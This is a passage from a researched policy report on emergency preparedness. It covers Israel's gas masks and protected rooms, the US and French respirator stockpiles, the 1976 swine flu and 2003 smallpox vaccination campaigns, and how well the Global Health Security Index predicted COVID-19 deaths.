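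Critics of the program wanted to end it mainly because they thought an attack was very unlikely. They said that no country had ever used chemical weapons against an enemy able to retaliate severely, and that Israel's ability to retaliate would deter Syria too. Iraq's decision not to use its chemical warheads in 1991 fits this view but does not prove it. Elran and Friedman also thought Israel spent too little on helping communities recover after an attack, and recommended using any savings from the program for that.

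Supporters of the masks pointed out that Egypt and Iraq had both used chemical weapons, and that Syria's weapons might reach armed groups that were harder to deter. Elran and Friedman accept that the masks offered simple, high-quality protection, even against a biological attack. Gilad Erdan, the minister for home front defense, argued that gaps in civilian protection were unacceptable. Syria had agreed to give up its chemical weapons, but nobody yet knew whether it would destroy them all.

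Elran and Friedman wanted to wait for proof of that destruction before ending the program, and their caution seems justified because the program would be slow to restart. When distribution resumed in 2010, it was planned to take three years, and it still fell well short. But the government had little reason to keep paying about $85 million a year for a program that left more than a third of civilians without a mask. It could have paid for full coverage or kept a smaller reserve for the people most at risk.

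### Protected rooms

Israel's longer-lasting response to the 1991 war was to change its building law. During the missile attacks, people had to choose between a basement, which was safer from explosions, and a sealed room upstairs, which was thought safer from gas. Two people in one house reportedly survived only because they ignored instructions and went down to the basement. Since 1992, new homes have had to include a protected space, or *mamad*, according to *Civilians under missile attack*, a study of trauma in southern Israel. A mamad is a reinforced room that residents can reach within seconds, and a household with its own does not need to crowd in with strangers. But as in Switzerland and Finland, such a rule does little for people in older buildings. During the missile attacks of 2025 and 2026, residents without a protected room had to reach a shared or public shelter before the missiles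 landed.

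## Respirator stockpiles in the United States and France, 2005–2026

Unlike Israel, which gave its gas masks to individual citizens, the United States and France stored respirators and surgical masks in government warehouses. They built these stockpiles in the mid-2000s, when health officials feared a bird flu pandemic. Both countries had large reserves when a different influenza pandemic began in 2009, but very little left when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020.

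### How a stockpile works

France's planners assumed that a pandemic would make up to 30 percent of the population ill, and that each patient would get a box of 50 surgical masks to avoid infecting others. That required about 20 million boxes, or one billion masks, according to a French Senate inquiry into the COVID-19 response. The government also wanted a billion FFP2 respirators, the European counterpart of the N95, for health workers, police officers and others whose jobs would expose them.

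Disposable respirators usually have a shelf life of about five years because their filters can deteriorate in storage. To keep a constant reserve, a government therefore has to replace a fifth of it every year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the price of an N95 at about a dollar. At that price, a reserve of 100 million costs $100 million to buy and another $20 million a year to replenish, excluding rent and staff. An emergency grant usually covers only the first purchase.

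Rotation can reduce the waste by sending respirators that are close to expiry to hospitals, which use them, and buying new ones for the reserve. But hospitals can take only as many as they normally use. In the 2009 pandemic, the French government distributed 180 million FFP2 respirators and got all but 48 million back. If hospitals took 48 million in an ordinary year, rotation could keep a reserve of about 240 million fresh, and France had 700 million. The Federation of American Scientists nonetheless recommends a rotating inventory of N95s for the United States. But federal officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that paying a private vendor to rotate stock generally costs more for cheap, long-lasting items such as respirators, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*.

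Masks also need a cool, dry warehouse. France's central depot stayed between 15 and 25 degrees Celsius, with controlled humidity, according to testimony to the French National Assembly. Finally, officials need a rule for dividing the stock when everyone asks at once. They can quickly send each region a share based on its population, or try to judge who needs masks most, which takes information they may not have.

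### The American reserve, 2006–2020

In 2006 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which then ran the Strategic National Stockpile, bought 104 million N95 respirators and 52 million surgical masks with special influenza funding. *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain* (Patel, D'Alessandro et al., 2017) describes this as a first step toward closing a large gap, and cites an estimate that health workers alone would need 1.7 to 3.5 billion N95s in a severe influenza pandemic. The 2006 purchase covered between 3 and 6 percent of that need.

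When the 2009 pandemic began, orders for N95s so far exceeded supply that manufacturers had a backlog of two to three years. Some of these orders were duplicates, because hospitals that received partial deliveries placed the same order with several vendors, and no one could tell how many respirators hospitals were using. CDC released three quarters of its N95s and a quarter of its surgical masks. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* puts the number of N95s released at 85 million, which would imply that the reserve had grown to about 113 million. Some hospitals received models that their staff had not been fit-tested for, to check that they sealed on the face, so the number of respirators delivered overstates the number used.

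In mid-2009, the manufacturers' trade association called for "immediate action" to restock. A federally backed task force also recommended replacing the roughly 100 million masks used in the H1N1 pandemic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked*. Neither the Obama nor the Trump administration replaced them before 2020, as the Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books* points out.

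The stockpile's budget was about $600 million a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020). At a dollar each, 100 million respirators would have cost a sixth of one year's budget to buy and about 3 percent of each later year's budget to replace. Officials could have afforded that many, but it would have been far too few for a severe pandemic. An adequate reserve of 3.5 billion would have cost almost six years' budget to buy. Replacing them would have cost $700 million a year, more than the stockpile's entire annual budget, so a reserve that size would have required much more money from Congress.

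### What crowded respirators out

Between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, the U.S. government committed about $4.8 billion from its regular and Ebola funds to medical countermeasures for the stockpile. GAO found that about three quarters of that money went to products for anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million, or 0.1 percent, to protective equipment.

Officials accepted this imbalance because an anthrax vaccine has hardly any buyers except governments, so its manufacturer may stop making it if the United States stops ordering. The vaccine also expires after four years, and much of the budget went to replacing existing stock. Builders and hospitals buy N95s all the time, so officials expected to find them on the market in an emergency. An interagency group of experts advised the stockpile to leave such products to the market when money was short, according to *The Strategic National Stockpile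 Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General.

The stockpile's managers had little room to change course. Its budget declined overall between 2010 and 2017, and they could not ask for more within CDC's budget without taking money from other CDC programs. They paid for storage, staff and security first, and then had to replace expiring products, including drugs that another federal office had developed and initially bought. Each successful new drug left less money for everything else. The expert group stopped meeting from 2018 to 2020, so purchasing decisions relied on a 2016 review of the stock.

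Relying on the market for respirators is riskier in a pandemic than in a local disaster, because hospitals everywhere need them at the same time and exporting countries may keep their own production. In August 2019, a federal exercise called Crimson Contagion simulated an influenza pandemic and found that manufacturers could not meet American demand. HHS circulated the results in January 2020, too late to act on them.

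Anthrax and smallpox are plausible weapons, so the money was not necessarily misspent. But a well-fitted respirator, unlike a stockpiled vaccine, also works against new airborne pathogens. Spending only 0.1 percent on protective equipment left the country with few defenses against them.

### Twelve million respirators

In December 2019 the stockpile held 12.6 million N95s, less than 1 percent of even the lower estimate of need. Officials told GAO that most of the stockpile's protective equipment dated from the response to the 2009 pandemic. Many of the respirators were therefore probably about ten years old, twice the usual shelf life.

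HHS used its influenza plan to divide pandemic supplies among the states by population. Between March 11 and 24, 2020, it sent out 90 percent of its usable supplies in three shipments, including about 12 million N95s, or one for every 27 Americans. Dividing by population made it hard to accuse HHS of favoritism, but it gave states with few cases as much per resident as states with full hospitals. On April 8, HHS said it was sending out all its remaining protective equipment (Biesecker, 2020, *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*).

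The HHS Office of Inspector General judged the distribution effective because staff followed their procedures and delivered nearly everything they had. Most states and hospitals had no reserves. Hospitals generally ordered supplies just before they needed them, which saves money on storage but fails when deliveries stop. Some ended up buying protective equipment from paint stores, car repair suppliers and beauty salons. States competed with each other and the federal government for supplies. By September 1, 2020, the federal government had supplied 92.4 million N95s, but shortages continued, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists.

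If officials had replaced the 100 million masks with N95s after 2009, they would have had about nine times as many N95s to send out in March. That would have helped hospitals through the first weeks, when new supplies were hardest to find, but would not have met the need for long.

### The French reserve, 2005–2020

By 2009 France had about 1.7 billion masks and respirators, eleven times as many as the United States had bought in 2006, for a population about a fifth the size. Xavier Bertrand, health minister from 2005 to 2007, had signed agreements with French manufacturers because his Chinese counterpart warned him that China would serve its own people first in an epidemic, as Bertrand thought France would too.

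The French government bought its last FFP2 respirators in 2009 and received them by the end of 2011. In 2012, officials decided to pause purchases until 2014, because they still had about 500 million respirators and hospitals had used so few in the 2009 pandemic, but they never resumed buying. The French Senate's annual figures add up to about 830 million expired respirators destroyed between 2010 and 2016, by which time only 700,000 remained.

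Health officials later justified this with two documents. In 2011 an advisory council recommended FFP2 respirators mainly for health workers and others directly exposed to infection, but it also told the government to keep and rotate a stock of them. In 2013 guidance from the national security secretariat reminded employers that they were responsible for protecting their workers and could decide whether to hold masks. The health ministry took this to mean that hospitals and doctors now had to supply themselves. Two former heads of the secretariat told a French National Assembly inquiry that the guidance was never meant to cover health workers, and the inquiry called the ministry's interpretation completely wrong.

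Even if the ministry read the guidance correctly, it did not check whether employers had bought respirators. In February 2020 it learned that hospitals in three regions had less than fifteen days' supply. One was Grand Est, which soon became one of the worst-affected parts of the country. Most health workers outside hospitals had no minimum stock of FFP2s.

The stock of surgical masks fell more suddenly. The government still counted 714 million at the end of 2017, but it had bought most of them in 2005 and 2006, and they had no expiry date. A stricter standard in 2014 prompted officials to have them tested. Officials first waited for 34,800 pallets to be moved to a new central warehouse, then took another two years to appoint a laboratory. In 2018 samples failed tests of filtration and breathability, and officials wrote off all 613 million of the older masks. The stable total had given no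 indication of the masks' condition, much as the markings on basements in American cities gave little indication of the condition of the water drums inside.

The tests may have been too strict for an emergency reserve. France had destroyed about 250 million of the failed masks by the end of 2019, and the rest remained only because the incinerator lacked capacity. According to Marisol Touraine, a former health minister, government laboratories tested the remaining masks in April 2020 and found that they still filtered almost as well as new ones. She had been in office for much of the delay and had an interest in saying so, but her account suggests that officials should test how well old masks work before destroying them.

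In October 2018, Jérôme Salomon, the director general of health, told the public health agency to order 50 million masks, with an option for 50 million more. The initial 50 million was fewer than the 72 million due to expire in 2019, and the agency did not place the order until July 2019. At the end of 2019, France had about 100 million valid surgical masks, or one and a half per resident.

### Did blame for overpreparing cause the decline?

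Roselyne Bachelot was France's health minister during the 2009 pandemic, which was much milder there than officials had feared. Critics attacked her for buying too many masks and vaccines. At her 2020 hearing before the National Assembly (*Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot*), the inquiry's rapporteur recalled that police had questioned senior officials after a referral from the national audit court, though nothing came of it. Many people in France now believe that later ministers learned from this treatment to prepare less.

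Bachelot thought it possible, telling the inquiry that the mockery and accusations had been so violent that she could understand if some of her successors were afraid. They might have concluded, she said, that doing too much was riskier than doing too little. But she declined to say whether money had influenced their decisions. Didier Houssin, the director general of health until 2011, told the French Senate that the government had more or less abandoned pandemic planning for political and financial reasons. One of the political reasons he gave was the complaint that it had "done too much". Both had been targets of the criticism, so they had reason to stress its effects, but Houssin had also seen the start of the retreat while working in the ministry.

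The timing only partly supports them. Bachelot says she added 500 million masks at the end of the pandemic, after much of the criticism had begun, bringing the total to 2.2 billion. The government kept more than 700 million surgical masks for another seven years. It lost most of them because it had neither rotated nor tested them, and fear of spending too much does not explain why testing took four years. The pause in FFP2 purchases came soon enough after the scandal to be a reaction to it, but officials also had half a billion respirators on hand and evidence that hospitals had hardly used them.

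Other causes have at least as much support. The French National Assembly inquiry blamed a false sense of security after 2009, a wish to save money, and the government's preoccupation with terrorism after the 2015 attacks. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that François Bourdillon, a former head of the public health agency, said some decision-makers did not really believe in masks for the general population.

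Salomon's emails suggest that he feared criticism for having too few masks. In 2018 an expert panel advised that if manufacturers could not guarantee supplies, France should hold a stock based on a need for one billion masks. Salomon wrote to the agency in February 2019 that publishing this would raise the question of why it had not built such a stock, and could force hasty decisions that would cause budget problems. The agency changed the text to present one billion masks as the need, but no longer as a size for the stock. Agnès Buzyn, the health minister, says nobody told her about the shortage until January 2020.

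In the United States, tight budgets and fading interest were enough to shrink the reserve by roughly 90 percent over the same decade, without a comparable scandal over masks. In France, the attacks on Bachelot probably made it harder to argue for new purchases, but they were not the main cause of the decline. The expert panel had offered a better way to judge such spending when it compared a stockpile to an insurance premium that one hopes never to need. The passage was quoted in a question to the French National Assembly.

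### Emergency buying

After neglecting respirators for a decade, the United States rushed to buy them. In fiscal years 2020 and 2021, it committed $6.1 billion from COVID-19 relief funds to supplies for the stockpile, including about $5.5 billion for ventilators and protective equipment. GAO reports that the number of N95s rose from 107 million in October 2020 to 626 million in February 2022, more than twice the government's goal of 300 million for a 90-day reserve. Yet the stockpile had only 79 million gowns and coveralls, against a goal of 265 million.

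Most of the respirators also arrived after the worst shortages. In January 2022 the government began giving away 400 million N95s to the public, almost two years after hospitals ran short.

Whether the extra 326 million respirators were wasteful depends on the goal. They were beyond what officials wanted for 90 days of COVID-19, but the whole reserve was still well below the 1.7 billion that health workers might need in a severe influenza pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists counts about 50 million essential workers in the United States, a broader group than the vital workers RAND identified. If each used one respirator a day, the reserve of 626 million would last less than two weeks. The clearer failure was buying hundreds of millions of respirators within two years, which would all expire at about the same time, with no settled plan to replace them.

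### The position in 2026

If respirators last five years, those in the stockpile in February 2021, when it held 307 million, had expired by February 2026, and the rest of the 2022 stock will expire by early 2027. The government may have given away or replaced many of the older ones, or extended their shelf lives after testing, but GAO's inventory figures stop in 2022. GAO also withheld the quantities that experts recommend for the stockpile's other products because officials consider them sensitive. Hospitals and states need to know how many respirators they should buy themselves, so secrecy makes less sense for respirators than for nerve gas antidotes, where an attacker could exploit a gap.

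Keeping 300 million N95s current would cost about $60 million a year, or 7 percent of the stockpile's 2022 appropriation of $845 million. That year, officials estimated they needed $1.8 billion to maintain their existing stock and buy newly developed drugs and vaccines, so respirators would again have to compete for funding with products that have no other buyer. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists all six recommendations from its COVID-19 audit as open, including one on the risk of relying on foreign supplies. In *ASPR Established Adequate Controls for Maintaining Physical Security and Inventory Records* (2025), however, its auditors found adequate security and records at the one site they examined.

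The stockpile appears to hold few or no reusable respirators. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* describes the great majority of the stockpile's respirators as foreign-made disposables and asks Congress to require reusable ones. Reusable respirators would ease the storage problem because an equivalent supply takes up about 1.5 percent of the space and the facepieces often last ten years, although the filters expire after about five.

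The prevalence of foreign-made respirators also suggests that the American factories that opened or expanded after 2020 did not become the stockpile's main suppliers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Congress has since rescinded payments meant to keep such plants ready between emergencies. It is unclear which of the new factories still make respirators. Those that do must rely on ordinary sales, competing with the cheaper imports that hospitals bought before the pandemic.

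States may not be able to fill the gap. Under the 2026 National Resilience Strategy, they are expected to keep their own reliable stockpiles, but many had already started throwing out the protective equipment they bought in 2020 as it expired.

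## Vaccination before an uncertain threat: swine flu in 1976 and smallpox in 2003

A vaccine carries some risk for every healthy person who receives it, while a respirator stored in a warehouse cannot hurt anyone. Israel's gas masks did kill people, but during missile attacks. The US government vaccinated civilians against swine flu in 1976 and smallpox in 2003, and both vaccines injured people although neither epidemic occurred.

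### An outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976, Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began catching influenza. One of them refused to go to the hospital and died after an overnight hike. On February 12, CDC's laboratory reported that he and three others had caught a swine flu virus. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. The Fort Dix virus had apparently spread from person to person, and people under 50 were unlikely to have any immunity to it.

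*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the health secretary who inherited the program, uses files and interviews to reconstruct what followed. It reports that thirteen recruits were known to have fallen ill and blood tests suggested as many as 500 had caught the virus. But an ordinary flu strain soon displaced it in the camp, and searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other Army camps and abroad found no further spread.

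### Making vaccine and giving it

CDC's outside advisers on immunization met on March 10 and agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody gave an estimate at the meeting. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked when officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. A reporter who was there recalled that Alexander got no answer.

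CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo that called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and proposed vaccinating 213 million people in three months, at a cost of $134 million. He gave the government two weeks to decide. The deadline made sense for ordering vaccine, because manufacturers grew it in eggs and had to secure a new supply, but injections could not begin for months, so the decision to vaccinate could wait. Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism is that Sencer combined the two decisions, so his superiors committed themselves to vaccinating the whole country when they only needed to order vaccine.

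The warnings also grew stronger on their way to the president. Health Secretary David Mathews told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976." Before the end of March, President Ford announced the program alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines. In July, Ford asked whether anything had changed. His top health official replied that a pandemic was still possible and that its probability was unknown. Most specialists by then thought it was becoming less likely every week, but officials had never estimated the probability, so they couldn't notice it falling.

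### Who would pay for injuries?

The four vaccine manufacturers needed liability insurance, and insurers did not want to provide it. In April, Merck's insurer warned that there was almost no price at which it could cover the swine flu vaccine. Insurers worried less about losing in court than about the cost of investigating and defending against millions of claims, including groundless ones. The president of one insurance company told Neustadt and Fineberg, "If the public was really endangered, the government should take the risk." Health officials negotiated only with the manufacturers and did not contact the insurers directly before June.

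By late July, manufacturers had 100 million doses in vats but had not put them into vials. Congress was in no hurry to pass a liability bill that would help drug and insurance companies. Then an unknown lung disease killed several people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and for four days investigators suspected swine flu. Laboratory tests ruled it out on August 5, but the scare had given the bill enough support to pass. Ford signed it on August 12.

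*Public Law 94-380* (U.S. Congress, 1976) required people injured by the swine flu vaccine to bring their claims against the federal government, which could then try to recover the money from a negligent manufacturer. The law did not guarantee compensation, because the government was liable only to the extent that it would be in other injury suits (*Varga v. United States*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 1983). The government later agreed that people who had developed one serious nerve disorder had to prove only that the vaccine had caused it.

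The dispute also delayed vaccination until October and may have made people suspicious. Sencer and J. Donald Millar, who ran the program at CDC, defend it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that the manufacturers' demand for protection suggested to the public that something was wrong with the vaccine. In January 1976, before anyone knew of the outbreak, CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by recommended vaccines. The proposal came back with a handwritten note: "This is not a problem."

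### Forty million vaccinations in eleven weeks

In a Gallup poll published at the end of August, 93 percent of Americans had heard of the program and 53 percent intended to get the vaccine. Vaccination began on October 1. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination.

The deaths were almost certainly coincidental. CDC estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on any given day. If a million people of that age were vaccinated, more than 100 would die within a day for unrelated reasons. CDC's staff had expected such deaths but did not warn the public, partly because they feared a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg think the staff should have prepared the states and the press for the deaths.

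The program recovered at first, from about 2.4 million vaccinations during the week of the Pittsburgh scare to 6.4 million in the second week of November, but the weekly number fell to 2.3 million in the second week of December. By then more than 40 million civilians, almost one in five Americans, had received the vaccine, twice as many as had ever received a flu vaccine in one season. Vaccinating them cost roughly $3 each.

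Uptake varied widely by place. Delaware vaccinated about 80 percent of its adults and New York City only about 10 percent. Houston reached 10 percent, while San Antonio, also in Texas, reached nearly a third. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that much depended on whether someone in the local health department believed in the threat, though they admit their evidence is thin. Most children went unvaccinated because they needed two doses of a type of vaccine that was in short supply.

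### Guillain-Barré syndrome

In November, a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination. In this disorder, the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis. About 85 percent of patients recover within six to nine months, and 3 to 5 percent die, according to the Institute of Medicine's Immunization Safety Review committee. CDC at first showed no interest in this one case, but within a week Minnesota had three more, and other states were finding cases too.

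*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) counted 1,098 cases nationwide between October 1976 and January 1977. Of these patients, 532 had recently received the vaccine, far more than expected when only a fifth of the population had. Early estimates put the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000 vaccinations and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. Decades later, the Immunization Safety Review committee concluded that the evidence favored a causal link in adults. According to the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?*, flu vaccines since 1976 have caused at most one to three cases per million.

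Officials suspended the program on December 16. Consent forms had to describe the vaccine's risks, and nobody yet knew how large this one was. Sencer and Millar believe the benefit would have clearly outweighed the risk if swine flu had been spreading, but only one case that wasn't directly linked to pigs had turned up all autumn.

### Was the risk worth taking?

At one death per 2 million vaccinations, vaccinating 40 million people would kill about 20, whether or not a pandemic came. Suppose that a pandemic about as deadly as the one in 1957 would kill 1 in 2,000 of the same people, or 20,000, and that the vaccine would prevent half of those deaths. Vaccination would then save 10,000 lives if the pandemic came, so it would save lives on average if the chance of a pandemic was above 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2 percent. The lowest of the advisers' private estimates was 2 percent, ten times that threshold.

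But officials could have stored the vaccine and used it only if swine flu reappeared. If waiting reduced the lives saved in a pandemic from 10,000 to 8,000, vaccinating early would save only 2,000 more people. Early vaccination would then be justified only if the chance of a pandemic were above about 1 percent. The advisers' March estimates were still above this threshold. By October, after months with no sign of spread, the true odds may have been lower.

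The calculation leaves out about 400 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, most of which were not fatal. Officials did not know about this risk when they started. Still, the calculation suggests that preparing in March to vaccinate was reasonable, and that the more serious mistake was failing to reconsider before October.

### Smallpox vaccine for health workers

Smallpox no longer existed in nature when President Bush announced a program to vaccinate Americans against it on December 13, 2002. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, officials feared that terrorists or a hostile state might release the virus. They planned to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers first, so that hospitals could treat the earliest patients safely, and then up to 10 million other health and emergency workers.

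Vaccination was voluntary for civilians but compulsory for the service members selected for it. By April 2003, 365,000 military personnel but only 29,584 civilians had received the vaccine, according to *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947* (Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004). In June, CDC's advisers recommended ending the program once the response teams had been vaccinated. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) reports that the civilian total approached 40,000, which was about 8 percent of the first target.

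The vaccine contained a live virus related to smallpox. Doctors already knew that it could cause serious complications, but heart inflammation became a major concern. *Concerns over cardiovascular manifestations associated with monkeypox immunization* cites a rate of 5.5 cases per 10,000 among 37,901 vaccinated civilians, or about 21 people. Of those, 43 percent went to the hospital and none died. If all 500,000 health workers had taken the vaccine, there would have been 275 cases at that rate. *A Prospective Study of the Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis* reports a rate of 16.1 per 100,000 among service members vaccinated for the first time, more than seven times the rate expected without the vaccine.

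Seven vaccinated people had also had heart attacks by March 28, and three of them had died. The vaccine was probably not responsible. Thorpe and colleagues examined death certificates from New York City, where more than 6 million people were vaccinated during a smallpox outbreak in 1947, and found no increase in cardiac deaths. Death certificates can't reveal nonfatal heart inflammation, so this finding does not rule out that the vaccine caused it.

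### Why health workers refused

The administration asked health workers to accept a known risk for protection against an attack, but could not show them how likely the attack was. The relevant intelligence was secret, and the invasion of Iraq in March turned up no smallpox weapons. The Institute of Medicine, an independent health adviser to the government, found that CDC never made the case for the vaccine, according to Relias Media's *IOM*. Volunteers risked a sore arm, missed shifts and, more rarely, passing the vaccine virus to a patient or a child at home.

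They also had little assurance of compensation. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 protected manufacturers and participating hospitals from lawsuits, but a nurse injured by the vaccine might have to rely on sick leave and workers' compensation, which varied by state. Congress created a dedicated compensation program only in April 2003, after most of the civilians who would ever volunteer had been vaccinated. Better compensation might have persuaded more people to volunteer at the start, though it would not have made the threat more believable.

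Waiting was also reasonable, because smallpox vaccine can still prevent or weaken the disease if given within a few days of exposure. A health worker who refused it in February could accept it after the first case. New Yorkers had come forward quickly for vaccination in 1947, when smallpox was in their city.

Compensation remains a weak point. People injured by vaccines and drugs used in a declared public health emergency generally can't sue the manufacturer and must apply to a federal program instead. ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* reported that the program had paid 51 claims, totaling nearly $6.5 million, and that most of the money went to people injured by the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. Payments can be tiny because the program covers only costs that other insurance has not paid. HRSA (2025), which runs the program, lists a payment of $30.93 for a case of Guillain-Barré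 syndrome.

### How much trust did the campaigns cost?

The swine flu program damaged CDC's reputation in Washington. Neustadt and Fineberg found that journalists, members of Congress and health professionals overwhelmingly remembered it as a fiasco. A television science reporter told them that CDC had "lost its innocence." When the next administration proposed a modest flu program in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came from the same people as the swine flu program.

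The effect on the general public is much less certain. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* repeats the claim that the program caused an "enduring public backlash" against flu vaccination. After the Pittsburgh deaths, polls showed that fewer people intended to get the vaccine, but that was a drop within one campaign. To establish a lasting loss of trust, researchers would need surveys that used the same questions before 1976 and for years afterward. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the overall effect on the public was small and possibly positive, since millions of people may have heard of flu shots for the first time, but they conceded that "nobody has good information."

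People still remembered the 1976 campaign in 2009. When another swine flu virus caused a pandemic that year, federal officials published information about the 1976 vaccine to reassure people about the new one. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* puts the number of reported Guillain-Barré deaths in the 1976 campaign at 25 and notes the common observation that the vaccine killed more people than the disease. That observation is true, but we can learn little from it about whether people refused later vaccines because of the campaign.

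The smallpox program also eroded the credibility of federal health officials, according to Brian Strom in BioSpace's *Smallpox Vaccination Program Fell Short*. Strom chaired the Institute of Medicine committee that followed the program closely, and the low turnout fits his view. But fewer than 40,000 civilians took the vaccine, so any damage was probably greatest among health workers and local health departments.

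### Keeping a vaccine ready

In *Reflections*, a later chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have ordered the vaccine immediately but made its use depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer's staff had considered storing the vaccine but rejected the idea. Immunity takes about two weeks to develop, whereas flu makes people ill within days, and air travelers could spread it across the country before vaccination caught up.

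Some skeptical state officials later said that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. The campaign's record suggests that this was optimistic. At the November rate of 6.4 million people a week, only about 51 million would have been vaccinated in two months. A visible outbreak would probably have raised demand, but Sencer's staff were right that waiting was risky. Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, but maintain that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake.

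The argument for waiting is stronger for smallpox, since vaccination still works shortly after exposure. The United States has stored more than 290 million doses, so it can protect people in an outbreak without exposing them to side effects before one. In August 2003, the Institute of Medicine's committee advised against offering the vaccine to the general public, and Strom stressed that vaccination was "not the only tool" for preparing (PBS, 2003). A hospital can be ready with few vaccinated staff if it has trained vaccinators and can isolate patients and get doses quickly.

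Officials can set decision points before they know how a threat will develop. In March 1976, they could have ordered the vaccine, begun trials and settled the liability question, while announcing that vaccination would start only if swine flu spread elsewhere. They could also have scheduled a September review of the odds. A public rule like this gives officials some protection from blame for doing too much or too little. For a deliberate release, the trigger might have to be a single confirmed case, because an attacker could strike several cities at once.

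Storing the swine flu vaccine would have saved little money, since the vaccine accounted for $100 million of the program's estimated $134 million cost. It also would not have revealed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. A trial would need about 300,000 volunteers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 100,000. A vaccine developed within 100 days of an attack would have the same problem. Officials could limit the harm by vaccinating the people in most danger first and watching closely for side effects before offering the vaccine more widely.

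## Masks, trust and national preparedness in the COVID-19 pandemic

In October 2019, about two months before China reported the first COVID-19 cases, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first among 195 countries for its ability to handle an epidemic. Early comparisons with death counts suggested that the ranking was worthless, but researchers still disagree about this. The pandemic also produced much better evidence than earlier emergencies had about what makes people wear masks.

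### How the index scored countries

Researchers scored each country for the Global Health Security (GHS) Index by using published information to answer a set of questions. The 2019 edition had 140 questions, and the average country scored just over 40 out of 100, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The questions fall into six categories: prevention, detection, response, health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes the quality of government and public confidence in it. By default, the categories count equally toward the total, according to the GHS Index's *Methodology*.

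The United States could therefore come first, with an overall score of 83.5, despite scoring zero on public confidence in government. It also ranked 175th on access to health care. In April 2020, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that helps produce the index, pointed this out in *The U.S. and COVID-19* and said that first place had never meant the country was ready.

The GHS Index's *United States* profile also gives the country 100 for risk communication and zero for exercising its response plans. The second score does not reflect the Crimson Contagion exercise, held shortly before, because the index counts only public information and the government had not yet circulated the results.

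### Why the first comparisons misled

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' preparedness scores with their deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31, where 1 would mean that deaths rose perfectly in step with scores. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the larger European Union countries and Britain and found a correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021, when countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths.

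Part of the explanation is that well-prepared countries count COVID-19 deaths more completely. Countries with weak testing can record as few as one in 50, or even one in 100, of these deaths. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and age strongly affects the risk of dying from COVID-19. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for these problems one at a time. Reported deaths rose slightly with preparedness scores. Correcting for missing deaths removed that pattern, and correcting for age reversed it.

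Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) compared age-adjusted excess deaths in 183 countries in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They estimated how many people in each country would have died if each age group had died at the American rate, then divided the country's excess deaths by that number. A ratio of 2 means the country had twice as many excess deaths as estimated. The world average was 1.79, and a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

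This result disappeared when the team instead used death estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Some of the researchers also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The team's main analysis used the 2021 scores, which other researchers had compiled during the pandemic.

In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson avoided the last problem by using the 2019 scores, and they analyzed islands separately. Regardless of their scores, islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because they could close their borders. In other countries, higher scores predicted fewer deaths, even after the team adjusted for income and corruption.

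Income may still explain much of the pattern. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found the same association across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021, but it weakened when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately. These groups are small enough that the analysis could miss a real effect, so the result does not show that preparation was useless.

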